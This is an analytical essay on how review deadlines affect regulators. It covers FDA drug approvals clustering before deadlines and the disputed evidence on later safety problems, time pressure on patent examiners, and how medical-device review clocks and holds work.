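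At every moment the reviewer either approves or waits. Waiting is valuable because approval is hard to reverse and the next piece of evidence might be bad, but it also delays the benefit of approving a good product. The best policy is to approve as soon as the reviewer's running assessment reaches a threshold. This threshold falls over the review, since new evidence matters less once the reviewer knows a lot.

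Now suppose the reviewer receives a reward, D, for approving by the deadline, where D could also be a penalty avoided. Carpenter and Grimmer find that the barrier drops by δD, where δ is the rate at which the reviewer discounts the future, and jumps back up once the deadline has passed. For example, if the barrier is normally 10 and the reward lowers it to 8, a product assessed at 9 passes on the last day of the review clock but not on the day after, although nobody has learned anything new about it.

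Some products that would have crossed the ordinary barrier a little after the deadline are therefore approved before it, so approvals pile up just before the deadline. A product still under review when the barrier jumps has to climb the extra distance, and in the model good news builds up gradually, while bad news can come in a sudden drop. Carpenter and Grimmer conclude that no approvals occur for a short time after the jump, but the model's random noise could still carry a few products across, so "almost none" is more accurate.

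False approvals also rise, because every bad product that would have cleared the higher barrier clears the lower one, and so do some others. In the simulations, small changes in the reward made almost no difference when it was low or high, but the error rate climbed steeply between 11 and 13 on the model's arbitrary scale. A legislator could try a mild penalty for lateness, see no harm, and then find that raising it slightly makes the results much worse.

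The least intuitive prediction is that a deadline can make approval times less predictable. It splits products into those approved on time and those approved late, and the gap between the two groups adds to the overall spread. If half of them took 6 months and half took 16, the average would be 11 months, but no company would wait 11 months. Whether the spread grows depends on the numbers. In one published simulation, the standard deviation rose only slightly, from 1,117 to 1,122 units of time.

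The FDA's record loosely fits the predictions. Carpenter and colleagues found that approvals clustered before the deadline and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems. Carpenter and Grimmer show that average approval times for priority drugs fell by over five months between 1988 and 2002, while the variation between drugs did not fall and may have grown. They suspect the deadlines are responsible, but drugs that the FDA refuses and later approves would also add to the variation, even if reviewers never asked for less evidence.

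### Trading time for staff

The formula for V(t) also shows how faster work can make up for a shorter review. The numbers below are illustrative, with s = 1 and time in months. σ² is 10 in the middle column and 5 in the last, where the lower value means that reviewers learn twice as fast.

| Months of review | Uncertainty left, ordinary rate | Uncertainty left, double rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
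| 2 | 0.83 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.63 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 12 | 0.45 | 0.29 |

At the ordinary rate of learning, ten months of review removes half the uncertainty, six months removes a little over a third, and two months removes a sixth. A team would need to learn twice as fast to remove half the uncertainty in five months, and five times as fast to do it in two.

Some of this speed can come from hiring more staff. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that review times fell by 3.3 months for every 100 additional FDA staff. They did not measure how much the reviewers learned.

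The formula has another weakness as a description of drug review. The main trials are usually over before the company applies, so a longer review does not bring in a steady supply of data from new patients. Reviewers learn by analysing a more or less fixed file, and once they have checked everything in it, they learn very little from further months of review. The formula better suits an evaluator who can keep running new tests.

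### Two problems with the model

In Carpenter and Grimmer's model, the reviewer gains a reward for approving a drug on time, but refusing it on time also meets the FDA's goal. If refusal earned the same reward, a reviewer at the deadline would choose whichever decision looked better on the evidence so far. The reward would discourage waiting without favouring approval, and a hurried reviewer would refuse some good drugs and approve some bad ones. The model therefore applies only to the extent that something else makes approving on time more attractive than refusing on time. Pressure from patients or the FDA's promise to minimise the number of review cycles could do that.

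The other problem is that, if the reward stays the same, moving the deadline later never reduces false approvals in the model and may increase them, because the lower barrier stays in place for longer. Approvals also come faster. In simulations with a reward of 6, the average approval took 63.9 periods when the reward was available for 10 periods and 35.4 when it was available for 30. If the model is right, the errors come from rewarding punctuality, and a short deadline causes no more of them than a long one. A legislator who accepted this would reduce the penalty for lateness and see no reason to grant extra months.

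That conclusion seems too strong because it depends on the barrier being lower by the same amount from the first day of the review onward. A reviewer with eight months left has little reason to lower the barrier yet, since the reward will still be available next month. On the last day, waiting means losing the reward. If the barrier drops mainly at the end, a later deadline delays the drop until the reviewer knows more, and false approvals could fall. Reviewers would probably agree, since they found six months inadequate far more often than ten.

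### The case for deadlines

Reviewers who stop sooner than they would like because of a deadline may have wanted to continue for too long. Carpenter and Grimmer define a false approval by the reviewer's own goals, but a reviewer who fears blame for a bad drug and doesn't suffer from delay may demand more evidence than patients would. Carpenter and Grimmer accept that regulators may value time differently from the public, and that the benefit of getting good products sooner may outweigh the harm from the added errors.

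Deadlines can also remove delay that doesn't improve the examination. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General, the time goals gave FDA specialists a reason to work on an application together instead of in turn, and to discuss it more. This may well have made reviews both deeper and faster, since a physician who hears about a statistical problem early can look into it. The median time to approve a standard new molecular entity fell from 27 months in 1993 to 19 months in 2001, though the roughly 700 extra staff paid for by the fees must account for part of that drop.

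Legislators have a more political reason to like deadlines. Gersen and O'Connell (2008) explain in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* that Congress delegates decisions to agencies because they know more, so it can rarely specify what they should decide, but it can specify when. Similarly, when an agency refuses to act, courts can usually only order it to act by some date. A deadline gives outsiders something to hold the agency to and helps companies plan. Wu (2025) cites a 1980 court opinion that delay can deprive companies, their competitors and the public of rights and economic opportunities.

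Deadlines usually draw staff away from work that has no deadline. Gersen and O'Connell raise this as a general problem, and there were signs of it at the FDA, where 59% of respondents to the Inspector General's survey had little time for professional development. Over several years, that could leave reviewers less skilled, which would affect even the reviews that finish on time.

But moving staff to other products can help when those products are waiting for review. Carpenter and Grimmer acknowledge as a limitation that the reviewer in their model has only one product and can study it indefinitely. In the ordinary-rate example above, an eleventh month on one drug would cut the uncertainty by about 0.02, while a first month on the next drug would cut it by 0.09. If the two drugs matter equally, the reviewer should move on, and a deadline makes that more likely. Deadlines are a crude way to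 do this, because easy and hard applications usually get the same number of months.

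## Whether decisions made near a deadline turn out worse

Carpenter and Grimmer's model predicts that approvals will pile up just before a deadline and that more of them will be mistakes. In *Deadline Effects in Regulatory Drug Review*, Carpenter, Bowers and colleagues (2007) distinguish these as the timing effect and the quality effect. A deadline can affect timing without affecting quality. If reviewers finish their analysis in the eighth month and sign the approval in the tenth, approvals will cluster at the deadline, but the drugs will be no more dangerous than if they had been approved earlier.

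Carpenter and colleagues also explain why the FDA's particular goal should produce a cluster of decisions just before the deadline. The agency promises to act on 90% of applications by a fixed date. In the eleventh month of a 12-month review, it can still count the application toward that 90% if it finishes soon. By the thirteenth month it can't, so it has much less reason to hurry. A goal for the average review time would have rewarded every month saved, whether before or after the deadline.

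### Approvals cluster at the deadline

FDA approvals almost certainly cluster just before review deadlines. In *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2008), Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn studied 313 new drugs that companies submitted between 1993 and 2004. They found that the FDA was 3.4 times as likely to approve a drug in the two months before its deadline as at other times.

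In 2012 Carpenter and colleagues published a month-by-month analysis of 1,034 new molecular entities approved between 1950 and 2008, many of them reviewed without user-fee deadlines. They adjusted for the size of the FDA's drug centre and which large company had applied. The table gives the chance that the FDA would approve a drug still under review in each month, relative to the chance for a drug at the same stage before the fees began.

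| Month of review | Priority drugs, 6-month deadline | Standard drugs, 12-month deadline | Standard drugs, 10-month deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the deadline month | 2.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| One before | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Deadline month | 17.5 | 11.7 | 7.8 |
| One after | 11.1 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Two after | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| Three after | 9.7 | 4.5 | 6.4 |
| Four after | 2.1 | 4.9 | 1.8 |

When the FDA moved the standard deadline from 12 months to 10, the peak in approvals moved with it. Nothing about the drugs themselves seems likely to explain this shift, so the deadlines very probably caused the clustering. Approvals dropped less abruptly after the deadlines than the model predicts. Priority approvals stayed frequent in the seventh month, and the fall in standard approvals after the tenth month was not statistically significant.

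Approvals rose again three months after each deadline, probably because the FDA can extend a review by three months when a company sends a major amendment. This affects the safety comparisons below. Carpenter and colleagues counted from the date of submission, so their comparison group included drugs approved on the last day of an extended review, even though the reviewers of those drugs also faced a deadline.

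### Eleven withdrawals

In their 2008 study, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn compared 97 drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before its deadline with 216 approved at other times. Seven of the near-deadline drugs (7.2%) later left the market for safety reasons, compared with four of the others (1.9%). After adjusting for other differences between the drugs, they estimated an odds ratio of 5.5. For an event this rare, that means a near-deadline drug was roughly five and a half times as likely to be withdrawn. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.3 to 27.8, so the data were compatible with either a slight increase or a very large one.

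The study found no link between safety problems and the length of the review. If speed alone were dangerous, the drugs reviewed fastest should have had the most safety problems. The slowest reviews should have had the most if difficult drugs both took longer to review and did more harm. Neither pattern appeared, which suggested that closeness to the deadline was what mattered, although the two effects could also have cancelled each other out.

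Clark Nardinelli, Michael Lanthier and Robert Temple disputed the count on the FDA's behalf in the same journal that year. They counted five of the 11 withdrawn drugs as approved near the deadline, rather than seven, and found that the difference between the groups was not significant.

| Withdrawals near the deadline | Withdrawals at other times | Crude odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 97 | 4 of 216 | 4.1 |
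| 6 of 97 | 5 of 216 | 2.8 |
| 5 of 97 | 6 of 216 | 1.9 |

Reclassifying two drugs out of 313 cuts the ratio by more than half and makes the result easier to explain by chance. If withdrawals were unrelated to timing, an average of about 3.4 of the 11 would fall in the near-deadline group. The chance of seven or more falling there would be about 2%, while the chance of five or more would be about 23%.

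Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn acknowledged errors in their data and corrected them. With data through 2007, they found odds ratios between 2.1 and 3.6. The association was in the same direction as before, but even the highest ratio was well below the original 5.5.

Disagreements over how to classify a drug arise easily because the classification depends on the drug's submission date, its priority status and any extension of its deadline. The FDA has the internal records, which is a reason to take its recount seriously, but it was also defending its own decisions. An outside group with access to those records would have been better placed than either side to classify the drugs.

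### The 2012 study

The 2012 paper also included a new safety analysis of 337 drugs submitted from 1993 to 2006. Most of them must have been in the earlier study, so this is better read as a second analysis of much the same history than as an independent replication. Carpenter and colleagues again compared approvals in the last two months before the deadline with all others. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of drugs the FDA had already approved for the disease, and the number of the company's previous approvals.

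Drugs approved near the deadline had 3.27 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.92 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The published standard errors imply 95% intervals of about 1.2 to 8.7 for the warnings and 1.5 to 32 for the withdrawals. The near-deadline drugs also had about 70% more safety alerts, which include letters and press releases from the FDA or the manufacturer. Companies were somewhat more likely to discontinue a dosage form of these drugs, but the difference was not significant.

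The intervals are wide, so 6.92 is only a rough estimate. Adjusting for disease is also difficult, because the 337 drugs treated 137 conditions, or about two and a half drugs per condition. That leaves few comparisons between drugs for the same illness.

Carpenter and colleagues tried several other methods. They used matching to compare each near-deadline drug only with drugs that had similar recorded characteristics. They also changed the length of the window and compared near-deadline approvals with approvals at the same point in reviews from before 1992. The results varied, but none was significant in the opposite direction. The comparison with earlier reviews is particularly useful because it helps rule out the possibility that drugs approved in, say, their twelfth month had always been riskier.

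### What reviewers may have skipped

Carpenter and colleagues found some evidence about how the harm might arise. In a sample of approvals from 1986 to 2006, drugs reviewed under deadlines were significantly less likely to go to an advisory committee before approval. Drugs approved in the final two months also seemed less likely to go to one than other drugs, but that result was significant in only one of two statistical models.

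Advisory committees spend much of their time on labels. Members discussed the label at all 26 meetings on new drugs in 2008, and the discussion was cursory at only two. A review without a meeting could therefore reach the right decision on approval and still produce a label with the wrong dose or a missing warning. FDA staff had raised a similar concern with the HHS Office of Inspector General, describing a rush to finish labels at the end of the process.

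Later black-box warnings may therefore be a better test of the deadline's effect than withdrawals. A new black-box warning suggests that the first label was too weak, and the label is the part of the review most exposed to time pressure in the last few weeks. A withdrawal instead suggests that the FDA should not have approved the drug, or at least not for so many people. Warnings are also more common than withdrawals, so chance affects the estimates less.

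Even so, a small rise in withdrawals would be serious. Carpenter and colleagues used reports sent to the FDA between 1996 and 2006 to estimate that each safety withdrawal was associated with 29,741 additional reports of a patient's death. They rightly call this estimate only suggestive. A doctor can report a death without knowing whether the drug caused it, and many deaths that drugs cause go unreported.

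### The second FDA reply

FDA researchers Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli objected to this study too. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they write that the data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. When they cleaned the data and added controls, they found that the link between time constraints and safety problems was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

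This is a serious objection, because Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn had already corrected mistakes in the earlier data. But the loss of statistical significance doesn't show that deadlines have no effect. With so few withdrawals, a careful study could easily miss even a doubling of the risk. The reply is a good reason to distrust the large estimates of 2012, but a weaker reason to conclude that the true effect is zero.

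The FDA then ran a study using its internal database. Schick, Miller, Lanthier and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, examined 219 new small-molecule drugs that companies had submitted from late November 1997 and launched before the end of 2009. By July 2016, 11 had left the market for safety reasons and 30 had received a new black-box warning. Mezher (2017) reports in *FDA Officials* that a drug's approval being close to its goal date did not predict either event.

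Two other things did predict new warnings. Drugs that already had a black-box warning at approval were 3.88 times as likely as other drugs to receive a new one, usually for an unrelated danger, and priority drugs were 3.51 times as likely as standard drugs. Priority drugs get shorter reviews, but they would probably have had more problems after a long review too, because the FDA gives priority to drugs for serious conditions, where doctors and patients accept more risk.

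Schick, Miller and colleagues conclude that these later problems "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review". That goes further than their evidence, because they tested facts that are easy to count, such as the number of patients in the trials, and a reviewer who reads the file can see much more. Some of Posicor's dangerous interactions, for example, had come up at an advisory meeting before approval.

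The study's result on trial size is also odd. Larger trials should make it easier to catch a rare side effect, yet trial size did not predict later problems either. Perhaps companies run larger trials when they already suspect a danger, or perhaps 41 events among 219 drugs were too few to detect a moderate effect. If there were too few events, the study could have missed an effect of deadlines for the same reason.

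Treating the first label as a fixed characteristic of the drug is also a problem, because the FDA settles it at the end of the review. If haste leads reviewers to leave out a warning, a statistical adjustment for whether the drug had one can hide part of the effect the researchers are looking for.

### Other groups of drugs

In a more independent test, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed all 222 new drugs and biologics that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010, according to HealthDay's *Postmarket Safety Events for 32 Percent of Novel Therapeutics* (2017). By February 2017 they had counted three withdrawals, 61 new black-box warnings and 59 safety communications, and 32% of the drugs had at least one of these events.

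The FDA had approved 23.6% of the products near a deadline (Healio, 2017). After adjustment, these had about 1.9 times the rate of safety events of the others (95% interval roughly 1.2 to 3.1). This seems the most believable estimate for drugs. It is much smaller than the early estimates, and much more precise because it draws on 123 events instead of a handful of withdrawals. With only three withdrawals, though, it provides almost no evidence about whether the FDA approved drugs it should have refused, and mainly shows that near-deadline approvals needed more warnings later.

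Products reviewed in under 200 days had fewer than half as many safety events as the rest (rate ratio 0.46). Reviewers can probably finish quickly when the evidence is clear, so this doesn't show that speed makes a review safer. But together with the near-deadline result, it suggests that the worrying cases are those where reviewers still had work to do when the deadline arrived.

Slow reviews show a similar pattern when the measure is time to first safety action instead of the number of events. *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions* (Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, 2026) covers 560 drugs approved from 2001 to 2019. Among 260 more recent approvals, a review of over 400 days was associated with a first safety action in about a sixth of the time otherwise expected, though the interval is very wide, from 3% to 73%. The natural explanation is that difficult drugs take longer to review and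 lead to safety problems sooner, not that longer reviews create danger.

### Hurried reviews or harder drugs

The same explanation could account for at least some of the near-deadline results. Suppose reviewers approve easy drugs in the eighth month and keep asking questions about doubtful ones until the tenth. The drugs approved in the tenth month will then have more problems, even if the deadline doesn't make the reviews any less thorough.

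A study that compares drugs by approval date cannot fully separate the effects of a hurried review from those of problems with the drug that worried the reviewers. Adjusting for disease or priority status helps only if those variables reflect the reviewers' concerns. For example, a reviewer may hesitate over a few strange liver results, which would not appear in a list of approval dates and disease categories.

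Late approvals were not the most dangerous in the 2008 study, which is some evidence for the deadline explanation. If difficulty alone explained the pattern, the hardest drugs should have missed the deadline and had the worst safety records. But late approvals often followed a refusal, further study and sometimes a better label, so their record might be better because the delay gave someone time to fix the problem. That would support allowing more time for difficult reviews, though it would not show that reviewers lowered their standards at the deadline.

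Changes in the deadline offer a better test. In 2012 the FDA in effect added two months to the review of new molecular entities. If the old deadline was causing harm, the excess of safety problems should have moved from approvals around the tenth month after submission to those around the twelfth, just as the cluster of approvals moved in 1997. If the excess stayed in the tenth month, the difficulty of the drugs would be a more likely explanation. Such a study would need enough drugs and several years of follow-up. It would also have to account for the FDA's looser adherence to its deadlines, which Carpenter and colleagues note began in March and April 2008.

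### December and the end of the month

Regulators also approve drugs in bursts when no official deadline is due. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, collected data on drug approvals from the United States, Europe, Japan, China and South Korea. If approvals were spread evenly, about 8% would come in December. The actual share was 15% in the United States and 21% in the other countries. Approvals also rose in the last ten days of each month, and in the week before Thanksgiving in the United States and before Lunar New Year in the Asian countries.

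These surges don't match the official targets, which run from the date of each application and differ between countries. They also don't match the FDA's fiscal year, which ends in September, when a push to improve the yearly total should produce a surge. Cohen and colleagues think reviewers are finishing pending work before a natural break.

The study used reports of suspected side effects in the United States and the European Union to measure safety. Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reports than drugs for the same diseases approved in the same year. Drugs approved at the end of a month had about 24% more reports in the United States and 8% more in Europe. Drugs approved just before Thanksgiving had more reports in the United States but not in Europe, where the holiday should make no difference.

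Drugs approved in December did not seem more novel in their chemistry or biological target, and the difference remained after adjusting for how widely Americans used them. Drugs approved in busier Decembers had worse records. When December's share of the year's approvals was 9 percentage points higher, the average drug approved that month had about 10% more reports in the United States.

Some of these estimates are less solid than the number of observations suggests. The American analysis with the fullest controls has 7,189 observations, but each pairs a drug with a disease, so a drug for four conditions appears four times with the same side effects. The researchers allowed for similarities between drugs for the same disease, but that does not fully correct for the repeated entries. Even on their own figures, the December result for the United States falls just short of the usual 5% threshold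 for significance, although the European one passes it easily.

Cohen and colleagues also checked whether companies were timing risky applications to come up for review in December. They used each American drug's submission date to work out when its review was due. Drugs due in December had no more side-effect reports than others, and possibly slightly fewer, which counts against the idea that companies were doing this.

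The test found no increase in safety problems among drugs due for a decision in December, which is a problem for the theory that December reviews are lax. Companies' submission dates seem unrelated to the danger of their drugs, so a December due date comes close to assigning some drugs to a December review by chance. That makes this test closer to an experiment than the main comparison is. The harm may fall instead on drugs that were due later but that reviewers finished early to reduce their backlog, or the American estimate may have been too imprecise to detect a modest effect.

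The estimate of deaths requires several more assumptions. About 77 drugs win approval each December in the United States and the European Union, and an average drug approved in another month has about 1,200 side-effect reports. An extra 20% for the December drugs comes to about 18,500 reports. In the American data, 7.6% of reports involve a death, which gives 1,400 deaths a year. Under other assumptions, Cohen and colleagues get up to 9,000. This calculation counts each extra report of a death as a death caused by rushed review, so even the lower figure is better read as an illustration than a count. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner. Cohen and colleagues point out that laxer review could do more good than harm if regulators are generally too cautious.

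The December evidence helps fill a gap in Carpenter and Grimmer's model, which rewards the reviewer for approving on time but not for refusing on time. Cohen and colleagues suggest why approval may be the easier way to finish. Agencies publicise how many drugs they approve, and the FDA uses the figure when it asks Congress for money. A refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and sometimes from patients, while nobody sees any harm it prevented. This makes a bias toward approval plausible, but the researchers could not check whether refusals also surge in December because they did not have the dates.

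One proposal would limit how many drugs an agency can approve in one month. Another would hold year-end approvals for a second look in January. If reviewers often changed the dose or strengthened a warning during that second look, this would be much more direct evidence of rushed work than a count of side effects years later.

### Time and depth in patent examination

None of these drug studies measures inspection depth. Their evidence that reviewers looked less closely is that more problems appeared afterwards. Frakes and Wasserman's study of patent examiners is stronger on this point because it covers the examination itself. They found that hurried examiners searched less and raised fewer obviousness objections.

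Obviousness objections are a good indicator of how deeply an examiner has reviewed a patent application. To reject an invention as not new, an examiner needs one earlier document that covers it. To reject it as obvious, the examiner usually has to find several documents that together cover it and explain why an ordinary specialist would have combined them. Examiners would probably cut this extra work first when time is short.

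The hardest drugs may be the ones still waiting at the deadline, a problem that the drug studies could not solve. The near-random assignment of patent applications addresses this problem too, because examiners do not get easier inventions just after a promotion.

Experience could also explain the higher grant rates, because examiners might approve more as they become more confident. Frakes and Wasserman could separate the effects of experience and promotion because promotions don't come at fixed intervals. In one set of tests, examiners granted less often as they gained years of experience, but their grant rate jumped at the promotions that cut examination time. So experience seems, if anything, to have made examiners stricter. Promotion may also bring more independence or less checking by supervisors, and that explanation is harder to rule out completely.

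Patent examiners had complained of time pressure. In a 2010 consultants' report for the Patent Office, a junior examiner described "essentially fighting for my life" instead of doing what seemed right. Frakes and Wasserman obtained the report through a public records request.

The same researchers later studied 1.4 million patent applications and estimated that doubling examination time would cut the grant rate by 19 percentage points, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). That projection is less certain than the original finding because it applies differences between examiner grades to a policy change for all examiners. An office that doubled examination time would also have to hire many new examiners or accept a longer queue.

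The patent study is only partly comparable to the FDA's situation, because the Patent Office limits the hours an examiner spends on an application, while a drug deadline limits the months before a decision. A patent applicant may wait several years for an examination that takes only 19 hours. The study is therefore good evidence that cutting examination hours makes the examination shallower and leads to more approvals. It can't show whether a calendar deadline reduces those hours, since an agency with enough staff could meet an earlier date and still spend the same number of hours.

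## Medical device reviews and clocks that can be stopped

When a drug reviewer asks the company a question, the review clock usually keeps running while the company prepares its answer, but in device reviews the FDA can stop the clock. A device reviewer can ask for a test that takes four months and still meet the deadline, which should remove one reason to settle for less evidence.

### Two routes to the market

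Most devices that need FDA review go through the 510(k) process, in which the FDA decides whether the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. According to *Medical Devices* (2009), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, higher-risk devices are supposed to go through the more stringent premarket approval process. There the company has to show that the device itself is safe and effective.

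The review route affects inspection depth more than any deadline does. In fiscal 2025, the FDA spent an average of 104 staff hours on a 510(k) and 2,077 on a premarket approval application, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*.

The current Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA) run until September 2027 and set these main goals:

| Goal | 510(k) | Premarket approval |
|---|---|---|
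| First substantive response | 60 calendar days, for 95% | 90 calendar days, for 95% |
| Decision | 90 FDA days, for 95% | 180 FDA days, for 90% (320 with an advisory committee) |
| Average total time, fiscal 2025 submissions | 112 days | 285 days |

FDA days are the calendar days on which the agency has an application under review, excluding time the application is on hold while the company answers questions. Total time includes the holds, and the FDA and the companies share responsibility for meeting the total-time goal. Trunzo (2025), writing for the device trade association AdvaMed, explains that negotiators added this goal to reflect how long patients wait for a device.

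### One application on the calendar

Suppose a company submits a 510(k) on 2 January 2026. The FDA has 15 days to check that the submission is complete enough to accept, and those days count toward the review deadline. Reviewers then compare the device with an older one and find that the company has not tested how the new coating wears. On 2 March, day 59, they send a letter asking for the test, which stops the clock.

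| Date | Event | FDA days used | Days elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 January | Submission arrives | 0 | 0 |
| 2 March | FDA asks for the test, clock stops | 59 | 59 |
| 10 June | Results arrive, clock restarts | 59 | 159 |
| 9 July | FDA clears the device | 88 | 188 |

The FDA has met its 90-day goal two days early, although the company has waited more than six months. The reviewers spent 29 days studying the results and could have taken 31.

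### FDA days and elapsed days

Actual reviews look much like this example. The figures below come from FDA's *Quarterly Update on Medical Device Performance Goals* (2026) and cover decisions up to 30 June 2026. They exclude premarket approval applications that went to an advisory committee. Later years would look misleadingly quick because many of their slower applications still await a decision.

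| Applications | Decided on time | Average FDA days | Average days on hold | Average total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 510(k), fiscal 2023 | 99.3% | 75 | 66 | 141 |
| 510(k), fiscal 2024 | 98.8% | 75 | 69 | 144 |
| Premarket approval, fiscal 2023 | 98.6% | 169 | 129 | 298 |
| Premarket approval, fiscal 2024 | 96.9% | 171 | 149 | 320 |

Holds take up nearly half the total time. At least 60% of the 510(k)s from fiscal 2024 spent some time on hold, so holds are a normal part of a device review.

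The FDA has done much worse on its goals for total time than on those for its own review time. The average total time for 510(k)s from fiscal 2024 was 139 days against a goal of 124, excluding the fastest and slowest 2% of cases, as the agreement prescribes. The premarket approval average for fiscal 2023 was 302 days against a goal of 290. The FDA attributes the 510(k) miss to time on hold and the premarket approval miss partly to the pandemic, when companies had longer to reply and FDA staff were busy with emergency products.

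FDAnews' *New Details Surface on MDUFA IV Reauthorization Commitments* (2016) reported an earlier deal to bring the average time to a 510(k) decision down to 108 days by fiscal 2022, but the average that year was also above target, at 147 days.

### Whether the pause protects depth

The clock stop weakens the argument that deadlines make reviewers ask for less evidence, because a reviewer can pause the clock by sending a letter. The clock stop is also more flexible than the single three-month extension in drug reviews.

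Reviewers' questions also seem to end some applications. Of the 3,462 510(k)s that the FDA accepted in fiscal 2024, it found 141 not substantially equivalent, and companies withdrew 230. The FDA deleted another 195, which it does when a company stops responding. Some companies must have left for commercial reasons, but others probably could not supply what the reviewers wanted. The average decision times exclude withdrawn and deleted applications, so they don't show the full effect of the questions.

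But the pause only gives companies time to answer. Reviewers still have to find the problems before the first-response deadline, and they often finish just in time. More than half of the first responses to 510(k)s from fiscal 2024 went out between day 57 and day 60. A reviewer who would have noticed the untested coating on day 75 may never ask about it.

Final decisions on devices cluster even more tightly around the deadline than drug approvals do. Nearly 60% of the 510(k) decisions came on FDA days 85 to 90, and more than half of the premarket approval decisions came on days 178 to 180. This could mean reviewers are short of time at the end, or just that they schedule their work around the deadline. The clustering does show that stopping the clock doesn't remove the pressure of the deadline once the clock restarts.

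The pause could also encourage unnecessary questions. A reviewer who is behind on day 59 can send a long letter, work on other files for three months and return with a month left on the clock. The company bears most of the burden. The total-time goal discourages this to some extent, because the FDA can earn extra fee revenue under the current agreement by meeting specified goals, according to FDA minutes of the negotiations. The agency missed one such combined goal for fiscal 2023 solely because of the total time for premarket approvals.

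Companies sometimes send major new material unsolicited, and the rules proposed to start in October 2027 would give reviewers more time to handle it. If an amendment to a premarket approval application arrives on day 60, before the FDA's first response, reviewers would get 60 more days. If it arrives after that response, they would get three-quarters of the days since filing, so an amendment on day 120 would add 90 days. This seems better than a fixed extension, because later material disrupts more finished work.

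### The dispute over questions

Device companies have long complained that reviewers ask for more information than they need and raise new questions late. A late question is especially expensive if the company has to run another test that it could have combined with an earlier one.

Since 1997, US law has required the FDA to consider the "least burdensome" way for a company to provide the evidence it needs, and to request only information necessary for the decision. The rule does not lower the standard a device must meet. For example, if a bench test would settle whether a new coating wears out too quickly, a reviewer should not ask for a clinical trial.

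FDA's *MDUFA Performance Goals and Procedures, Fiscal Years 2028 Through 2032*, the draft of the next agreement, limits when reviewers can raise deficiencies. The first deficiency letter has to include every deficiency and rest on a complete review, and a supervisor checks it before it goes out. Later questions must arise from the company's answers, unless management agrees that the first letter missed an important new issue bearing on safety, effectiveness or equivalence. The FDA also has to explain the basis for 95% of the deficiencies it cites.

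Reviewers have good reasons for some late questions. A test result can reveal a fault that nobody suspected, and a review may need six or more specialists, in fields such as sterility, software and cybersecurity, who don't all finish at the same time. The rules allow late questions, but a reviewer has to persuade a manager that the issue is important before knowing the answer, so minor worries are probably the ones that reviewers drop. Drug reviewers face the same difficulty with odd results that are not yet explained.

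Requiring a standard template for submissions does not seem to have reduced the FDA's questions to applicants. After the agency made an electronic template mandatory for 510(k)s in October 2023, the share it turned away at the initial check fell from 20.5% to 5.4%. But the average number of review cycles hardly changed, from 1.67 to 1.69, and the average hold grew by two days. The template may have fixed missing paperwork without improving the evidence. The initial check also became more technical, so the two rejection rates are not fully comparable.

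Differences between review offices give companies a better argument. In fiscal 2024, the orthopaedic office averaged about 111 days in total to decide a 510(k), while the office for eye, ear, breathing and dental devices averaged 168. The second office may have harder devices or more demanding reviewers, but the averages don't show which. The draft agreement commits the FDA to work on consistency in at least one area each year.

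Reviewers sometimes avoid a formal hold even when this makes them miss a deadline. In fiscal 2025, they cleared two 510(k)s late, on days 91 and 98, after settling the remaining questions informally, which FDA considered the least burdensome approach. A formal letter would have stopped the clock and kept both reviews on time, but the companies would probably have waited longer.

### Recalls and workload

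There are no well-known studies of devices like those of drugs approved near their deadlines, so it is unclear whether devices the FDA clears on day 90 cause more harm than those it clears on day 60.

A device study could use a much larger sample than the main drug studies, which had a few hundred drugs over more than a decade. The FDA decides about 3,000 510(k)s a year. Researchers could compare recalls of similar devices that the same office cleared early and late. But simple devices probably finish early, so researchers would again struggle to tell whether recalls came from a hurried review or a difficult product. The FDA's time records offer a better measure, because researchers could test whether devices that got unusually few review hours had more recalls later.

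Recalls are also an imperfect sign of a bad review. A company may recall a device because of a factory fault that began after clearance, and some dangers emerge only after years of use. GAO noted in a December 2025 report on recalls that since 2021 the FDA had received over 500 reports of deaths in connection with a breathing machine for sleep apnoea. These reports don't prove that the machine caused the deaths, or show whether a longer review would have found the problem.

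Staffing has become a concern since the cuts of 2025. The device centre received 21,780 submissions of all kinds that year, up from 20,727, according to MedTech Dive. RAPS, the regulatory professionals' society, reported that an FDA speaker at a 2026 industry conference described reviewers as "limited in bandwidth". Average hours per application do not yet show a clear decline. Between fiscal 2024 and 2025, they rose from 1,967 to 2,077 for premarket approvals and fell from 106 to 104 for 510(k)s. These averages are crude, because the FDA divides all the hours worked in a year by the number of reviews it finished, but they are some of the most direct evidence on depth of review that any regulator publishes.

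### Reviewers whom manufacturers pay

A manufacturer can also pay an accredited outside organisation to do the main review of an eligible 510(k). The organisation sends its review and recommendation to the FDA, which makes the final decision. Congress created the programme in 1997 to make reviews faster and more efficient, according to In Compliance's *FDA Releases Third-Party Review Performance Report*.

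Few companies have used the third-party review programme for 510(k)s. By January 2018, only one of the seven organisations then in the programme had completed at least five reviews, according to FDAnews' *FDA Reports Underused Third Party Review Program for 510(k)s* (2018). The FDA had accepted 11 submissions from that organisation. More recent FDA totals imply that outside reviewers handled no more than about 3% of 510(k)s in fiscal 2024.

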